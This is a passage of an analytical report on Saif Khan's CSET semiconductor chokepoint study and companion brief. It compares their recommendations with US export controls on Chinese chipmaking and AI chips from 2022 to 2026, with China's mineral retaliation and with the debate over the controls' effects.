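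Khan foresaw that China might retaliate with controls on gallium and rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as magnets and polishing slurries. He rated the gallium risk as only moderate. Nearly all chips use silicon wafers, not gallium compounds, and the United States bought only half its gallium from China. Potential world supply was also several times current output, and producers outside China, which were probably holding back because of surpluses, might produce more if China imposed controls. For rare earths, he pointed to 2010, when China briefly curbed exports. Its share of world mining then fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018, but it still processed virtually all mined rare earths, including those from the United States.

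China did retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce has introduced export licences for one group of materials after another:

- gallium and germanium in August 2023, and graphite that December
- antimony in September 2024
- tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium in February 2025
- seven rare earths in April 2025

If "carbon" in the report means graphite, these orders cover six of the ten materials that the United States did not produce. None of them covers magnesium. In December 2024 the ministry went further and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

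The rare earth controls had the greatest effect, through shortages of magnets rather than chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets within weeks. In May 2025 the United States had told the main EDA vendors to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted that restriction in July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare earth exports. Minerals have few of the chokepoint features in the report's endnote, since they are cheap and other countries have deposits. But those features mostly determine how long a chokepoint lasts. New refineries take years to build, and control of a cheap material can give as much leverage as control of an expensive machine until they open.

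China added much broader rare earth export rules in October 2025 and suspended them a month later, until 10 November 2026, as part of a truce with the United States. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, until 27 November 2026. Both dates have now passed, so buyers would need to check whether the ministry has renewed the suspensions. Earlier licensing requirements, including those for gallium, tungsten and the first seven rare earths, stayed in force under the truce.

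## How much did it influence US export controls on China?

The report identified China's chokepoints, and its recommendations appeared in a companion brief that Khan wrote alone. In October 2022, the United States adopted rules on chipmaking tools that resembled the brief's advice. However, its rules on finished chips went much further than Khan had recommended, and it acted before its allies had agreed to join. Starting in 2021, several people from CSET, including Khan, also joined the government, so the rules could resemble the brief even if no official had relied on the published text.

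### What the companion brief advised

Khan argued that governments should first slow China's construction of advanced fabs by denying it machines, materials and EDA software. If that failed or proved politically impossible, their second goal should be to slow Chinese progress in chip design. Success at either would keep China dependent on foreign chips or designs, so governments could pursue a third goal, controlling who in China got advanced chips.

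For machines, the simplest option was to restrict lithography alone. Only the Netherlands and Japan had to agree, and a fab without the right scanner would have no reason to buy the rest of a production line. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could restrict other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching and inspection. Khan also considered restricting both lithography and these other tools, which would be harder to administer but would guard against a Chinese breakthrough in any single machine. The United States would also lose sales of its own, so it could more credibly ask its allies to give up theirs.

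Each control needed a node threshold, so that China could still buy tools for older chips. Khan compared four.

| Threshold | Cost of using older chips instead, relative to 5 nm | China's projected 2021 tool purchases within the threshold | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Boldest, but China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
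| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | $0 | Long-lasting, but perhaps too weak to matter |

Khan preferred 28 or 16 nm and kept 5 nm as a fallback. He estimated that American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose $920 million in gross margin over two years at 16 nm, compared with $6.3 billion at 28 nm. He proposed that governments make up such losses with research funding, partly to win over the allies.

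The brief also recommended that licensing officers presume denial when the buyer was a Chinese fab, because case-by-case review had usually ended in approval. Governments could exempt fabs in China that American or allied companies owned. The brief recommended applying controls only if every producing country took part. Khan cited satellites, where unilateral US controls had led foreign firms to start serving the customers that American firms had to turn away.

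Khan recommended continuing chip exports for peaceful commercial use but refusing them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and companies working with the military. He warned that broad controls could do the US industry severe and irreparable harm, because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips.

Khan proposed tougher controls on the chips used to train leading AI systems. Exporters would report their customers, and governments would then stop sales to anyone who developed AI unsafely or for military purposes. He accepted unilateral action for these controls, and called the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to take it.

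### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

| Subject | Companion brief, January 2021 | US rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Fabs first, then chip design if that failed; chips only after success | Fabs and chips at the same time |
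| Threshold for fabs | Preferably 28 or 16 nm | Logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, plus advanced memory |
| Licences for fabs | Presumed denial for Chinese fabs, possible exemptions for allied ones | Presumed denial for Chinese-owned fabs, case-by-case review for allied ones |
| Allies | All producing countries or none | The United States alone at first |
| Chips | Refuse dangerous users, allow civilian sales | Licence needed to sell powerful AI chips to anyone in China |
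| Chips made abroad | Foreign direct product rule, used sparingly | Foreign direct product rules for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 listed organisations |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No control |

The closest match is in the treatment of fabs. BIS defined advanced logic partly by its non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, and Khan's list of chokepoints uses the same boundary. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because every leading chipmaker had adopted such transistors by the 14 nm node and anyone looking for a dividing line would probably have found that one.

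Khan and the administration differed over chips because they had different aims. Khan wanted China to keep importing most advanced chips, because its dependence would give democracies leverage over how it used them. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rules, said in The Wire China's interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that future wars would depend on AI and that the administration wanted to keep as big a lead as it could. An exemption for civilian buyers makes little sense under that policy, since a commercial AI company's progress also narrows the lead.

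### Allied controls and later US policy

In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the American controls. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment began that July, and Dutch controls on the newer ArF immersion scanners began in September. Chinese fabs therefore had nine to eleven months after the American rules to buy from allied toolmakers. Estevez thought the result was close to parity, but American firms could no longer service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, while their competitors had more freedom. Estevez said he had cared more about stopping major repairs than routine servicing. Khan had similarly wanted strict controls on technical data to keep foreign firms from repairing machines that China had already imported.

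The Biden administration kept tightening its rules. The 2022 rules covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the result in China as the A800. The October 2023 revision dropped the data-speed condition. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, the administration added a rule on how foundries check their customers, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which The Wire China described as an attempt to restrict chip exports to many countries besides China. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

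Chip export policy then loosened under President Trump. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls into something like a bargaining chip. A former official who had served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that export controls "aren't in vogue". That December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

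In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers.

This looks more like Khan's 2021 advice than the 2022 rules did, because approved Chinese companies can buy the chips. But he had singled out AI chips for closer supervision, and he has since argued against selling them. In late 2025 he warned in papers on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips (the H200 is a Hopper) that exports would erode the American lead in computing power.

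The sales did not last long. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter and then left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) dated the company's announcement to 17 November.

### Two recent tests of the brief's advice

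Khan warned in 2021 that a Chinese buyer could avoid chip controls by renting computing power from a cloud provider, perhaps through a shell company. He suggested that providers check the identity and plans of very large customers, and that these customers be required to get a licence whenever they would have needed one to import the chips. He wanted the United States to arrange this with the other countries that host big providers.

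The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on the problem in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), although the Associated Press had reported that it applied immediately.

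The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or owned from there. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule shares the brief's purpose and its idea of a threshold, but it regulates the supply of chips to the data centre, whereas Khan concentrated on the customer's purchase. The United States also imposed the rule without waiting for the host countries.

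The rule is also weak evidence of CSET's influence because it came almost six years later. In its announcement, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) with writing it. By then the loophole was well known. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close it, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) linked the rule to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips.

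Congress is meanwhile considering the MATCH Act, which would put allied cooperation under much more pressure. The bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. His first aim was to get the bill removed from the annual defence legislation, where its inclusion had made it more likely to pass. He also argued that the bill would hurt European industry, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026).

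Khan's brief offers some support to each side. Khan preferred agreement, but he also suggested that the United States could use its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips as a bargaining tool, and could block EUV scanners through their American components if the Dutch would not block them. Estevez dislikes the bill because a blanket rule would take away room to negotiate. He added that some governments had preferred an American order because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

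### The evidence of influence

Some of the policy predates the report. The Trump administration had opposed the sale of an EUV scanner to China and used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for items needed only by fabs working at 10 nm and below. Estevez described the Biden controls as a continuation of this work and gave Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, much of the credit for it. He did not mention CSET or Khan.

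Estevez's account deserves weight because he signed off on the rules, but it does not rule out CSET's influence. He took over BIS only in the spring of 2022, and much of the earlier work on China policy took place at the White House. Continuity with earlier policy also explains the legal tools better than the scope of the rules. Before 2022, US policy mostly targeted individual companies such as Huawei and SMIC, but the October rules applied to every advanced Chinese fab, as the brief had recommended.

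Official documents show that people in Washington used CSET's work. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it, published its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny licences to export EUV and ArF immersion equipment to China, which is very close to Khan's first option. Both this report and the White House's supply-chain review, published that June, cite CSET's research on chips. The review was mainly about American dependence on foreign suppliers, so its citations are weak evidence of influence on export controls. The commission's report is better evidence, but the commission was not independent of CSET, because Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of its fifteen members.

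The strongest evidence of influence is Saif Khan's work in government. According to his biography at the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he now works, he was a director for technology and national security at the NSC. He was later counselor to the commerce secretary, coordinating AI policy, and also advised the House committee on China. A biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory where he was a visiting professor, confirms the NSC post. His work there covered semiconductors, but neither biography gives dates, so they do not show that he helped write the October 2022 rules.

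Some of his former CSET colleagues also joined the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, previously a senior fellow at CSET, ran the NSC's technology directorate. Matheny held senior technology posts at the White House until mid-2022, when he left to head the RAND Corporation. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, became a White House adviser on AI. According to the summary of ChinaTalk's retrospective programme *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, technical understanding influenced chip policy more than lobbying did. This fits the idea that CSET's expertise mattered, though a former researcher might be expected to believe that anyway.

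All of this could have happened without the report changing anyone's mind. A person who spends two years studying lithography takes that knowledge into government whether or not the study is published. Khan and Carrick Flynn had also already made the main argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published in April 2020, nine months before the report.

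The authors and their colleagues most likely had considerable influence, and the brief some, mainly on the commission and on the treatment of fabs. The report's own influence was probably smaller. It gave officials a common description of the industry and figures they could cite, which is useful for drafting a list of controlled machines but not for deciding whether to control any. Officials clearly had their own reasons where the rules differ from the brief, on allies and civilian chips.

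### The dispute over results

Critics say the controls cost American companies sales and sped up China's replacement of American technology. Jensen Huang, who has an interest in the matter as Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has no such interest, estimated in 2024 that US suppliers had lost $130 billion in market value after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers.

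Sales at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking tools, doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms. A Chinese fab manager who expects to lose access to American tools has good reason to accept worse local ones and help their makers improve them.

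Estevez rejects this argument. He says China had announced its plan for self-sufficiency in 2015 and would have spent the money anyway. He is right about the plan, and Khan put Chinese chip subsidies at $15 billion a year before the 2022 rules existed. But the best Chinese fabs had kept using foreign machines despite the subsidies. The controls probably did speed up the replacement of those machines, though nobody can say by how many years.

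Supporters' best evidence is China's limited supply of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's total output of AI computing power in 2025 would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's. In late 2024, the best chips that Chinese firms could produce were about five years behind, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). Estevez told The Wire China that Chinese developers had to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, which used more power and cost more. He conceded that the controls would lose their effect over time. Their purpose was to slow China down while American firms kept advancing.

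Supporters of the controls mostly blame gaps in them for the progress China still makes. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says that China had exploited dangerous loopholes for years. An earlier investigation by the committee found that the five largest American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, the year the Dutch controls began. ASML said it was largely filling older orders for machines that make less advanced chips. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC also made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips because Huawei had ordered them through other companies.

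Toolmakers cannot easily claim that the controls ruined their business in China, since their sales there grew by two-thirds, to $38 billion, although much of that buying was stockpiling and may not last. The results of the controls are also a poor test of Khan's plan, because he had in mind a strict, coordinated embargo on advanced fabs, and the actual policy let China buy large amounts of equipment.

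The United States imposed the kind of broad restriction on AI chips that he had advised against, and its chip industry did not suffer the irreparable harm he had warned of. American firms' share of world chip sales has risen since, because demand for AI chips elsewhere more than made up for lost sales in China. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter gives a rough idea of the revenue lost to the restriction. At that rate, sales to China would bring in almost $10 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the $425 billion of chips that American firms sold in 2025. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's newest chips would presumably bring in far more.
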